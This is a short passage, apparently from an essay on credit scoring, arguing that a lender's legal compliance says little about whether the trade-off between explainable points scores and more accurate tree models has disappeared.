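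A lender could also close the gap and still break the law. If its points score matched the trees exactly but had 400 lines, sending the applicant all 400 would not be concise. Whether a company complies is therefore weak evidence of whether the trade-off has gone. That would change if lawmakers required models whose results applicants could work out for themselves. The lender would then have to use its short points score and accept the 75 extra defaults a year, or however many there were by then.
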